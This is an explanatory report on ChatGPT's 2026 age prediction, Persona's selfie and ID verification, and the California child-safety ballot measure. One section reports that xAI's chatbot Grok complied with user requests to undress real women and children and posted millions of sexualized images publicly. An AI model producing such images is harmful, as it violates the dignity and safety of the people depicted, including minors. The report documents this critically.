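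Topics are the important addition. Ortutay (2026), in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*, had already reported in August that OpenAI's estimates drew on users' "types of queries". The software may have used topics from the start, since the January list was incomplete, or OpenAI may have added them later, since it said in January that running the system would help it learn which signals improve accuracy.

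The topics people discuss probably reveal more about their age than the time of day they use ChatGPT, but those topics also come from what they write. The phrase "general topics" suggests broad categories, such as schoolwork, but OpenAI does not explain on the page how it derives them.

The age-assurance industry already called this method age inference. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* puts OpenAI's software in the same category as YouTube's and objects to the word "prediction", which normally means forecasting. OpenAI itself uses "estimate" to describe what the model does.

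### What happens to an account

If an updated prediction suggests that a user may be under 18, OpenAI applies the teen protections, even if the user's stated birth date makes them, say, 24 and OpenAI has so far treated the account as an adult's. Since August 18, 2026, this has meant moving the account into ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes this version as the automatic default for anyone who the system estimates is a minor or who gives an age from 13 to 17.

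The user receives an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using the teen version. OpenAI didn't mention these notices in January. It told users only that they could check their settings to see whether it had added safeguards.

The settings page shows the account's age category but does not let the user edit their birth date. An adult who mistyped the year at sign-up has to verify their age through Persona, which asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that they are 18 or older, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on the account.

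Unless the user verifies their age, the category can change again in either direction. According to the help page, an account leaves the teen version when a verified birth date shows that its owner has turned 18, or when ChatGPT "determines" that the user is an adult. OpenAI does not define "determines", but the word seems broad enough to include a new prediction. If so, a wrongly flagged adult might get the adult version back by waiting, though OpenAI does not say how long that could take. The same process could also move a 16-year-old to the adult version if their habits came to resemble an adult's.

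Age prediction stops once a user is verified as an adult, so adults won't have to prove their age again each time their habits change. But if a child later takes over an account that a parent has verified, the software won't detect the change.

OpenAI says that people who don't want it to predict their age can verify with Persona if the option is available to them. Many adults can't do this because the option doesn't appear in the settings of accounts that OpenAI already identifies as belonging to adults. In late 2026, a fault in the phone apps showed the option to some people who couldn't use it. People who object to age prediction but can't verify can write to OpenAI's privacy address.

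### How software turns signals into a decision

OpenAI has not published its model's design, but developers usually train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, on examples for which they know the right answer. For age prediction, these would be accounts whose owners' ages they know. They would describe each account in numbers, such as the share of messages sent on school-day mornings or the number of days since sign-up. During training, the program adjusts the weight of each number until its output matches the known ages as closely as possible.

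The trained program can then combine the numbers for an unfamiliar account into a score, usually between 0 and 1. It flags every account whose score is above a threshold that the developers have chosen.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, used a simple version of such a rule to find Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds. The researchers told a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to treat a stated age, a mention of middle or high school, or signs of parental control as strong clues. Homework, exams, prom and bullying counted for less. Slang and an emotional tone were weak clues, which were not enough on their own to establish the writer's age.

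The study instructed the model to answer "teenager" if it found a direct statement of age, a very strong clue plus a moderate one, or at least three moderate clues that clearly fit teenage life. Lowering the threshold to two moderate clues would flag more teenagers, but also more college students. The study used the answers to screen posts and did not treat them as verified ages.

*Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges from a conversation alone whether the speaker is a minor, and returns a confidence score and a yes-or-no label. The system has to attach each clue to the right person, because a mother may ask about her daughter's exam and a 40-year-old may describe being bullied at school. Adults who are studying are also difficult to classify, so the researchers deliberately included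 university students and people preparing for professional exams, whose conversations share much of their vocabulary with those of schoolchildren.

The researchers tested the system on Chinese dialogues they had generated for the test. On a measure that combines precision and recall, it scored about 6 percentage points higher than a model of the same family without their added structure. Half of the test dialogues involved minors, so precision would be lower on a service where most users are adults. OpenAI's model has an advantage because it can also use the account's history.

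### An invented example

If 10% of a service's users are minors, the odds that a randomly chosen user is a minor are 1 to 9. Each signal multiplies these odds by its frequency among minors divided by its frequency among adults.

If 60% of minors but only 20% of adults are active mainly after school and late in the evening, an account with this pattern gets a multiplier of 3. If 40% of minors and 10% of adults often ask about high school subjects, that signal has a multiplier of 4. The user has also stated an adult age. Nearly all adults do so, and if 30% of minors do too, the multiplier is 0.3.

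| Information about the account | Multiplier | Odds of being a minor | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Active mainly outside school hours | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Often asks about high school subjects | 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| States an adult age | 0.3 | 3.6 to 9 | 29% |

The probability is the first number in the odds divided by the sum of both, so odds of 12 to 9 give 12/21, or 57%. This user is more likely than not to be a minor before the software takes the stated age into account, but probably an adult afterwards. A 50% threshold would leave the account in the adult version, and a 25% threshold would move it to the teen version, even though about seven in ten such users would be adults.

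A prediction can also override a birth date. In this example, another signal with a multiplier of 4 would raise the probability from 29% to 62%. A stated age is weaker evidence the more often minors lie about theirs. If 80% of minors gave an adult age, its multiplier would be 0.8, and the probability in the last row would be 52% instead of 29%.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that among minors, and separately among adults, the presence of one signal doesn't make the other more or less likely. Real signals are rarely independent. For example, a high school teacher who prepares lessons in the evening uses ChatGPT at the same hours and for the same topics as a student, and the teacher's job explains both.

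Suppose adults who ask about high school subjects use ChatGPT at the same hours as minors who ask about them. Once the software has counted the topics, the hours provide no further evidence of age. Their combined multiplier is then 4, not 12, and the probability before accounting for the stated age is 31%, not 57%. The simple calculation gives the higher figures because it counts much the same evidence twice. A trained classifier can correct for some of this overlap because it sets all the weights together, but only if its training examples include enough people like the teacher.

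For a new account, the software may have only a stated adult age. In that case, the odds in this example are 0.3 to 9, or a 3% chance that the user is a minor. That low figure comes entirely from the base rate and a typed birth date. OpenAI promised a safer default when it has incomplete information, but a threshold on the score could not provide one here. OpenAI would need another rule, such as requiring a minimum amount of history before anyone gets the adult version.

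OpenAI has not announced a minimum number of prompts for the estimate. A reader who commented on the Biometric Update article praised the safer default but asked how many prompts the software would need to reach a reliable conclusion, and how long adults would be kept on the restricted version in the meantime. The help page describes accounts that move to the teen version after using the adult one, which suggests that at least some people start on the adult version, apparently based on the birth date they entered.

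Zhang and colleagues had to settle the same question for their benchmark. Their system labels the speaker an adult when a conversation contains too little evidence, but they stress that this label does not verify that the person is an adult. They suggest that a deployed service could ask for clarification or apply a more cautious policy.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has not published the model's threshold or error rates. When it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, seven months into the rollout, it had not said how accurate the system was in testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*.

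OpenAI has not described the training data either, and getting good examples may be the hardest part of building such a system. Stated ages are plentiful, but they are wrong for the minors the model is supposed to find. A classifier trained on them would treat a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 as an example of an adult. Persona's verification results are more reliable, but they come mostly from people who wanted to leave the teen version. OpenAI can use them to identify many of the adults it wrongly flagged but very few of the minors it missed, who have no reason to verify. If it relies heavily on these results to improve the model, it will reduce the number of wrongly flagged adults faster than the number of missed minors.

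There are no published results for different groups of users, and a single overall error rate could hide large differences between them. Adults who are finishing high school late, teach teenagers or work evening shifts might all look younger than they are, while a teenager who has left school for a job might look older. The software could also be less accurate in countries with different school hours, or in languages that were rare in its training data.

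OpenAI has also not explained what it does about users who seem to be under 13, the minimum age for ChatGPT. The model described in its announcement estimates whether someone is under 18, so it does not need to distinguish a 10-year-old from a 17-year-old. If it doesn't, a 10-year-old who gave a false birth date would at best get the rules written for ages 13 to 17. Such cases are probably not rare, because many children under 13 use AI chatbots. Closing the accounts of users predicted to be under 13 would enforce the age limit, but an adult misjudged this way would lose their account, which is much worse than getting some extra content limits.

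### Does age prediction profile everyone?

To find minors among its users, OpenAI must also estimate the ages of adults. Biometric Update complains that the system gathers "ever more data", ostensibly to protect young people but also to improve the model. Zhang and colleagues regard unnecessary profiling as an error in itself. Their system first decides whether there is a good reason to estimate the speaker's age, and a single mention of school or an emotional message is not enough. OpenAI has not described a comparable step, and its announcement presents age prediction as a general feature of the consumer plans.

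The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues more broadly that age gates create new forms of surveillance and threaten people's ability to find information online without having their identity tracked across sites and apps. EFF mainly objects to laws that require age gates, whereas OpenAI presented its system as its own policy. The worry about tracking also applies more to identity documents than to a score that one company calculates from its own records. Unlike a passport, however, those records can reveal what a user has asked the chatbot about.

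The best reply is that checking everyone's age would be worse for most people's privacy. Imagine again a service with 90 adults and 10 minors, whose software wrongly flags 6 of the adults. If the service checked everyone, all 90 adults would have to show a face or a document to get the adult version. With age prediction, only the 6 flagged adults would have to, and they could decline and use the teen version. OpenAI also already has people's chats and the times they wrote them.

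I would accept this as a case against checking everyone's ID, but it doesn't justify every signal.

OpenAI needs users' conversations to run ChatGPT, but analyzing them to estimate age is a new use of that data. People who take seriously Altman's comparison of chatbots to doctors and lawyers may not expect OpenAI to estimate their age from what they discuss. The intrusion is fairly small if the software records only that a conversation was about schoolwork, but larger if OpenAI builds a lasting record of each person's interests.

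Where verification is available, users can stop the profiling by giving Persona a selfie or an identity document. This is also awkward for anyone who cares about privacy, because the profiling was supposed to make handing these over unnecessary.

Under European Commission guidelines, as Lueks and colleagues explain, an online platform should process only the age-related information it strictly needs and, when several methods are about equally effective, choose the least intrusive. By that standard, age prediction is preferable to checking everyone's documents if it finds a similar share of minors. If it misses many more, platforms must choose between more privacy and more protection for minors, and people can reasonably disagree about that choice.

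Each signal can be judged by how many more minors it helps OpenAI find. Using conversation topics, for example, is easier to defend if they help identify many minors whom OpenAI would miss from active hours and account history alone. After months of running the system, OpenAI may well have these figures, but it has not published them.

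## How a wrongly flagged adult proves age through Persona

An adult whom OpenAI's software has mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by submitting a selfie, an identity document or both to Persona. In January 2026, OpenAI promised that these users would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access with a selfie, but it didn't mention documents. By November, its help page opened with a notice that verification was not available to every account.

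Adults can still verify their age at any time if a new prediction moved them out of the adult version. Others have to open the verification page in a web browser and see whether Persona's process starts to find out if they can verify. These probably include adults who have been in the teen version since mistyping their birth year at sign-up.

### The check, step by step

The user opens Settings, then Account, then Age, and selects "Verify age". Persona then handles the verification, and its requirements depend on the country.

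The user takes the selfie live with a phone or webcam, which makes it harder to pass off a picture of someone older. OpenAI lists passports, driver's licenses, national identity cards, residency permits and employment authorization cards as common examples of accepted documents. The document must be valid and show the user's full name, birth date and face. Users may cover identity numbers, such as a Social Security number, before photographing it. Persona then reads the birth date and checks that the selfie matches the photo on the document, so a teenager can't simply use a parent's license.

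Estimating age from a selfie is a different task from matching the selfie to a document. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* that age estimation analyzes a single face, while face recognition compares two images to check whether they show the same person. Biometric Update complained in January that OpenAI had described the process as fast and simple without plainly calling it biometrics or facial recognition.

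The teen protections may remain for a short time after a successful check. Someone who cancels partway can try again later. After too many failed attempts, the user has to contact support, though OpenAI does not say how many are allowed. An adult who fails can usually keep using the teen version of ChatGPT.

### What OpenAI receives and when Persona deletes the images

OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or the document. It receives the user's date of birth or "an age prediction", which here probably means Persona's estimate from the face. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* had described the result in January as a yes or no.

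A yes or no on whether the user is an adult would be enough to lift the limits, but a birth date is more useful for a teenager because OpenAI can move the account to the adult version when the user turns 18. OpenAI stores whichever it receives, and its general privacy policy applies. The help page gives no date for deleting the information.

Persona deletes the selfie and the document within seven days of verification. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported a promise of immediate deletion. In early 2026, PC Gamer's *Following Discord's suit, OpenAI will also predict your age* quoted a help page's promise of deletion after verification, with no period given. By August 18, according to Notebookcheck, the limit was seven days. OpenAI may have changed the period or only stated it more precisely.

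Hanaoka and colleagues note that age estimation software can work without storing the photo. Persona might want the images for a few days to investigate fraud, for example, but OpenAI's help page doesn't explain why they are kept. The page also doesn't make clear whether the seven-day limit covers images from people who fail the check or give up halfway.

### The Italian rule

In Italy, people must verify their age to keep using ChatGPT, and Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document. In early 2026, users had 60 days to verify after they were first prompted before OpenAI disabled "certain features", according to the help page that PC Gamer quoted. OpenAI now deactivates the accounts of people who miss the deadline. It attributes such checks to "legal requirements" without naming a law.

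This rule is separate from age prediction. In August, OpenAI's help page still described age prediction as coming to the EU, so an Italian adult could face the check even if no software had flagged them.

An Italian user whose account OpenAI has deactivated can recover it through Stripe, a payments company, without signing in. The Stripe check restores access but doesn't change the account's age category, so an adult in the teen version also has to verify with Persona to leave it. OpenAI's statement that it does not receive the images applies only to Persona.

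### How software judges a face near the age of 18

Persona says its selfie check has three steps. The software first checks the lighting, sharpness and size of the face, and requests a better picture if needed. A neural network then estimates the person's age. Finally, the system applies rules set by Persona's business customer to either accept the estimate or require another form of proof.

Persona says it developed the software with more than a million images that it and a partner collected with consent. It also says it never trains on the selfies people submit, which addresses a worry ChatGPT users had raised. The partner is presumably Paravision, a face-analysis company, since its *Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial Analysis* says Persona uses Paravision's age-estimation model.

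The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average gap in years between estimated and real age, in either direction. Persona reports three tests: a partner's set of about 200,000 samples, a British conformity test with about 2,000, and an Australian government trial with about 2,800. The average error was 1.4 to 1.8 years for teenagers under 18 and 1.5 to 2.3 years for young adults.

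Even errors this small would let many 17-year-olds pass as adults. Services therefore often set a buffer, accepting only people whose estimated age is some years above the legal limit. Persona recommends a buffer of 2.5 to 3 years, so a service with a limit of 18 would require an estimate of about 21.

As an illustration, suppose the estimates form a bell curve around each person's real age, with an average error of 1.8 years:

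| Real age | Passes if the estimate must be 18 | Passes if the estimate must be 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 33% | 4% |
| 19 | 67% | 19% |
| 21 | 91% | 50% |
| 25 | over 99% | 96% |

The buffer stops most of the 17-year-olds, but four in five 19-year-olds also fail. With a larger buffer, even more young adults fail. Persona reports that when it required an estimated age of at least 25, no one under 18 passed, but only about 2% of people aged 18 to 20 did.

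Real errors are also less regular than a bell curve. In the Australian trial, Persona's software estimated one 15-year-old's age as 62, and no sensible buffer would have stopped that child from passing as an adult.

OpenAI has not published the minimum age estimate it requires or explained what happens when an adult's estimate is too low. In Australia, Persona's system started with a selfie and asked for a document only if the estimate was close to the age limit or the image was poor, according to the Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Persona*. ChatGPT's check may work the same way, but OpenAI says only that the requirements depend on the country.

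### What NIST has measured

NIST, the US standards agency, tests age-estimation software that developers choose to submit. The August 2025 edition of Hanaoka and colleagues' report covers 33 algorithms from 20 developers, but none from Persona or Paravision. An update in May 2026 added algorithms from four companies, but not Persona, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Persona lists NIST among the organizations that have evaluated its technology but gives no age-estimation result from NIST. Persona may be referring to a different NIST test, such as one for face recognition.

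The products NIST tested differed widely in accuracy. On photos from US immigration offices, the average error for people aged 18 to 24 ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years. When NIST required an estimated age of at least 25 to pass, the best algorithm passed about 2% of 17-year-olds and the worst passed 52%. When it required at least 28, the range was 0.5% to 26%.

Persona's figure of zero at 25 looks better than all of these, but it comes from different photos and covers everyone under 18, including younger teenagers, who are much easier to tell from adults than 17-year-olds.

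NIST also measured the cost to adults of a higher threshold. These are the results for the latest of three algorithms from Yoti, the company that used to check ages for OpenAI in Italy:

| Required estimate | Minors who pass | Adults who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% |

The column for adults gives every age from 18 to 71 equal weight, and hardly any 60-year-olds fail. The adults ChatGPT flags are probably younger on average, because students behave more like teenagers than retired people do. A larger share of them would therefore fail at the same threshold.

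A second attempt can also produce a different result. NIST ran the algorithms on almost 2,000 daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, and the estimate changed by about one to three years on average from one day to the next, depending on the algorithm. A 22-year-old who fails one day might pass the next, but so might a 17-year-old, which is a good reason to limit attempts.

### Who is likely to fail

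Adults in their late teens and early twenties, and older adults who look young, are the most likely to fail a selfie check. A document is the safer option for them.

The selfie check is also less accurate for some groups. Among 18- to 24-year-olds in the partner's test, Persona's average error was 2.9 years for South Asian men and 2.0 for white men. In the Australian trial, its average error was 1.4 years for people with the lightest skin and almost 2 for those with the darkest, though the latter group had only 206 samples. These averages don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so a larger error doesn't necessarily mean that more adults in a group would fail.

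Adults without a valid identity document, including those whose license has expired, can prove their age where a selfie is enough. Where Persona requires a document, their only option seems to be contacting support. According to Lueks and colleagues, whether an age-assurance method excludes particular groups is one of the main tests in the European Commission's guidelines for online platforms.

People without a camera on their computer can switch to another device. If they can't take a selfie, OpenAI lets them use a government ID instead. Persona then has no selfie to compare with the document, so a teenager who claimed to have no camera could try a parent's license. It is unclear how this exception works in Italy, where Persona may require both a selfie and an ID.

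### What wrongly flagged adults complained about

In November 2025, two months before OpenAI announced the rollout, paying subscribers complained on Reddit and X that ChatGPT had misclassified them as minors and prompted them for government ID, according to PiunikaWeb. Some threatened to switch to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude.

One subscriber asked why paying by credit card did not already prove their age. OpenAI's 2023 plan for Italy included a small credit card charge as one way to prove age, and British rules for pornography sites also allow card checks. However, a teenager may be paying with a parent's card.

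Another subscriber said they replied to OpenAI's email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and that OpenAI then corrected their age by hand without asking for ID. If that is true, staff could accept other evidence, which would help adults without documents. But the story comes from one person's post, and OpenAI's current help pages don't offer this option.

TechRadar reported similar complaints after the January rollout. Some users objected more to having to verify their age than to being wrongly flagged. One wrote that they would cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Others suspected that the company was preparing to demand proof of identity from everyone.

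These posts confirm that the software wrongly flags some adults, but they can't show how many, because people it classifies correctly have no reason to complain. They also suggest that some adults will leave ChatGPT or stay in the teen version rather than send Persona a photo, so the number who verify will understate the number wrongly flagged.

### The dispute over Persona's exposed files

In February 2026, security researchers found 2,456 of Persona's files openly accessible on the internet, according to The Rage. They were examining the company because Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, had tried it for age checks. The finding gave a new argument to people who distrusted the Persona check in ChatGPT.

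The files contained the Persona code that runs on users' devices. Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the code covered 269 possible checks. The software could compare faces with watchlists, look for politically prominent people, search for negative news coverage in categories such as terrorism and espionage, and assign risk scores. The server was connected to FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for US government use, and the researchers believed it belonged to a government verification system.

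Persona's investors added to the suspicion. They include Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture firm. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for the US government.

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that the files were a readable version of code that every user's device already receives. He conceded that leaving them online was not good but did not consider it a major vulnerability. He said customers choose from the 269 checks, and that an employer's background check needs more of them than a social media platform's age check. He denied any relationship with Palantir or the US immigration agency ICE, and said Persona was seeking FedRAMP approval for its work checking employees' identities.

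Persona later gave further details to the security company Malwarebytes, which added them on March 13 to its article *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026). Persona said that the files came from an isolated test environment, that the exposure revealed no personal data, that no customer used all 269 checks, and that the company did not work with any federal agency.

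The two sides largely agree on what the files contained but disagree on what that implies. The code is evidence of what Persona's software can do, but it doesn't show which checks Persona runs on ChatGPT users. Neither Gioino nor Malwarebytes reports that anyone obtained these users' selfies or documents.

Discord and Persona both told Gioino that their trial lasted less than a month and ended before the researchers found the files, so the exposure can't explain why the trial ended. Discord already had reason to be careful, because in 2025 hackers had accessed the government IDs of more than 70,000 of its users through another contractor, 5CA. That breach is better evidence of the danger of collecting identity documents than anything in Persona's files.

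Song said Persona deleted the trial data, including images, immediately after verifying each person. Discord's terms for the trial allowed up to seven days, the same limit OpenAI now gives. Both can be true if seven days is only a maximum. Persona told Malwarebytes that its customers control how it handles and deletes data. If so, OpenAI sets the limit for ChatGPT users and decides which of the 269 checks they go through. OpenAI's help page mentions only the selfie, the birth date and the match with the document.

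## Davos, the Grok images and the California ballot measure, January 2026

When OpenAI launched age prediction on January 20, 2026, several governments were investigating xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualized images of women and children. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced its support for a proposed California law that would have required chatbot companies to estimate their users' ages.

ChatGPT's own safety record was in dispute that week too. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, linked ChatGPT to deaths in a post on X. Altman replied that almost a billion people used ChatGPT, some of them in "very fragile mental states", according to The Deep View's *Can ChatGPT age checks keep kids safe?*

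### The Grok images

Grok has a public account on X, the social network that xAI owns, where users can ask it to alter photos. In late December 2025, many began asking it to undress real women and children or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

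There are two main estimates of how many were sexualized, one from these New York Times reporters and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online hate:

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 31 to January 8 | December 29 to January 8 |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What they counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women or children |
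| Share of all images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The reporters used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The center also used AI to help classify its sample. It counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its total includes some fairly mild ones. The lower figure is the safer minimum, but only the center estimated the number of images of children.

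Its sample contained 101 sexualized images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. Judging from a picture whether someone is under 18 also adds uncertainty.

The center did not look at the original photos or the requests, or determine who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some adults may have asked for pictures of themselves. The missing information about consent matters less for the images of children, because no one could properly have agreed to them.

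Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke their laws. Indonesia and Malaysia also announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*. On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation on the network to paying users. About a week later, it said it would no longer let anyone ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. X declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. But as of January 22, Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual content in private.

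Age prediction would have done little to prevent this harm, because it estimates the age of a chatbot's user, and people could be harmed by these images without using Grok. Briefly describes one case in which Grok altered a selfie that a schoolgirl had taken before school. A teen version that refused such requests might stop some teenagers from making pictures of their classmates, but adults could still make them, so a chatbot has to refuse these requests from everyone.

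OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI*, published in April 2026, recommends that companies refuse requests for AI-made abuse images, detect repeated attempts, have people review serious cases and improve their reports to the authorities. None of these steps requires an estimate of the user's age.

### What Lehane said in Davos

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was in Davos that week for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. *WEF Davos 2026* (2026), a January 20 article in the Indian outlet Business Today, quotes him calling child safety "a major priority". He said OpenAI was introducing age verification, models for users under 18, parental controls and a ban on companion-style bots for children.

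Lehane used "age verification" loosely, since OpenAI was launching age prediction. The article appeared on the morning of January 20 in India, when it was still January 19 in California, so he probably gave the interview before OpenAI published its announcement.

Lehane said that OpenAI supports global standards and works with AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, Japan and elsewhere. He did not say that any government had asked for age prediction.

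Business Today drew the contrast with Grok. Its headline places Lehane's remarks "amid Grok outrage", and the article describes the images between his quotes, but he doesn't mention Grok, xAI or image generation in any of those quotes. Lehane did compare OpenAI with its rivals in another Davos interview, for Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*, where he credited OpenAI's "front-runner status" to its innovation.

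### Two rival ballot proposals become one

In California, supporters of a proposed law can put it directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. Common Sense Media took this route after Governor Gavin Newsom's October 2025 veto of a bill it had sponsored. The bill would have required companion chatbots, which are designed to act like a friend or partner, to meet safety requirements before companies offered them to minors. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

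Common Sense Media's proposal was even stricter than the bill. It would have banned certain chatbot behaviors and let minors sue over harm, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. On December 5, a lawyer acting for OpenAI filed a competing proposal, which CalMatters (2026) described as largely reflecting existing law. In a statement from his office, state senator Steve Padilla, who had written that law, called OpenAI's initiative "deceptive" and accused the industry of trying to freeze future regulation.

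OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, on January 9. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the measure and OpenAI fully supported it. Legally, however, the joint text amended the initiative OpenAI had filed in December, so OpenAI still controlled whether it went ahead. The merged measure left out the clause that would have let families sue major AI companies, according to a report on MEXC.

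### What the measure required on age

The official text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have required chatbot companies to use technology designed to separate children's accounts from adults'. A company would have had to treat the technology's estimate as the user's real age unless it actually knew otherwise. If the software classified a 15-year-old as an adult, the company would have had to apply the protections for minors only if it knew the user was under 18. If the software classified a 30-year-old as a minor, the company could have lifted those protections only once it knew the user was an adult.

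Companies could instead have relied on a verified age or on an age signal from an app store or a device's operating system. If they could not determine a user's age range, they would have had to apply "default protective safeguards appropriate to the risks".

The measure described a system very close to the one OpenAI launched 11 days later, and both leave open how accurate the software must be. The measure set no maximum error rate, so a company whose software failed to identify most 16-year-olds as minors might still have complied with the age section. Yearly independent audits could have exposed inaccurate software, but the full reports would have gone to the state attorney general and stayed confidential.

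Much of the rest, including the parental controls and the alerts to parents with linked accounts, also resembled what ChatGPT already had. The measure's limits on romantic role play were looser than OpenAI's own rules for teenagers, covering only role play that was sexually explicit, told the child to do something sexually explicit, or materially interfered with real relationships. The audits and yearly risk assessments would probably have been the biggest changes for OpenAI.

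### The objections

On February 4, eight leaders of child-safety, technology and civil society groups wrote to the legislators who would review the measure, objecting to it (Bennett, Haworth and colleagues, 2026). Their strongest objection was about enforcement. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, including the duty to estimate age. Penalties would have been at most $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for willful misconduct or false information. These amounts would matter to a company of OpenAI's size only if the state counted a great many violations.

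Families could still have sued under the existing chatbot law, or individually for actual harm under other state laws. A case like the Raines' could therefore have gone ahead, but its unfair business practices claim, one of the seven in their suit, could not have relied on a breach of the new duties. The letter also warned that the measure appeared to prevent class actions. Its clause protecting lawsuits covers only people who sue as individuals, though the text does not ban class actions outright.

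Another objection was that the measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, which excluded purely psychological harm. That definition would have narrowed the risk assessments considerably. But the letter's claim that the child protections covered only severe harms is overstated, because other clauses dealt with eating disorders, explicit sexual content and emotional dependence.

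Bennett and colleagues also argued that the measure weakened a California law that requires app stores and operating systems to send apps a user's age range starting in 2027. The measure did leave a gap in how companies had to treat that information. If an app store reported that a user was 15 but the chatbot company's software estimated 20, the measure allowed the company to use the store's signal but did not require it. It also did not specify whether receiving that signal counted as knowing the user's age.

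The critics were less accurate about alerts to parents. The letter says a company would have had to be certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the text required only a material risk. But it did let the company withhold an alert if it had good reason to think notifying the parents would be bad for the child. The critics thought this gave companies too much discretion, though it could also protect a child with an abusive parent.

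If voters had approved the measure, lawmakers could have changed it only by a two-thirds vote in each house and in ways that furthered its purposes. California generally requires another public vote to change voter-approved laws, so this rule was more flexible than the default, but it was much stricter than the simple majority required for ordinary laws. John Bennett, who signed the letter, worried that the state could not respond quickly to new dangers, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He also objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups it usually worked with. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind the vetoed bill, told Axios' *Inside California's upcoming year in AI* (2026) that she had no part in the drafting either and wanted different enforcement.

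### How the campaign ended

California cleared the measure for signature gathering on February 10, and supporters needed 546,651 valid signatures. Two days later, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and the AI policy group Encode AI welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with it.

OpenAI had paused the campaign but had not withdrawn the initiative. In March, more than two dozen organizations asked it to withdraw the initiative and dissolve its campaign committee, according to Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns*. Adam Billen of Encode AI argued that OpenAI was using the measure and the committee's $10 million to threaten lawmakers. If they passed rules OpenAI disliked, it could pay for signatures and ask voters to override them. Such a threat was credible while the measure could still qualify for the November ballot, but Decrypt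 cites no direct evidence that OpenAI made one.

OpenAI also funded the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child-safety organizations to endorse policy goals. Some people involved did not know about the funding, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, which drew on reporting by the San Francisco Standard.

The legislature wrote its own bill, SB 1119, with Padilla and Bauer-Kahan among its authors. Newsom signed it on September 10 with support from both OpenAI and Common Sense Media.

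### Was OpenAI writing its own rules?

EPIC (2026), a privacy group that joined the March letter, said the measure "was designed to protect OpenAI, not children". OpenAI presents the measure as part of a longer effort to protect teenagers. OpenAI (2026) claimed "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" in an August letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1119, and listed determining users' ages among the requirements it supported.

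The case that OpenAI acted out of self-interest is strongest on enforcement. OpenAI had opposed the 2025 bill, and the joint measure left out the right to sue that Common Sense Media had wanted. OpenAI already faced several lawsuits over ChatGPT, so it had an obvious reason to prefer enforcement by the attorney general alone. It also hid its role from potential allies, which makes its public account harder to trust.

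Self-interest explains less about the age rules. OpenAI had announced age prediction in September, before either side proposed a ballot measure, and Common Sense Media wanted age assurance too. A legal requirement would have added little work for OpenAI, which was already building the system, while competitors without one would have had to catch up. The requirement would have given OpenAI a commercial advantage, but it would also have extended protections to children who use other chatbots.

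James Steyer, the chief executive of Common Sense Media, said he compromised because he wanted to avoid confusing voters with competing measures. LAist reported that he presented the deal as a way to get most of what he wanted.

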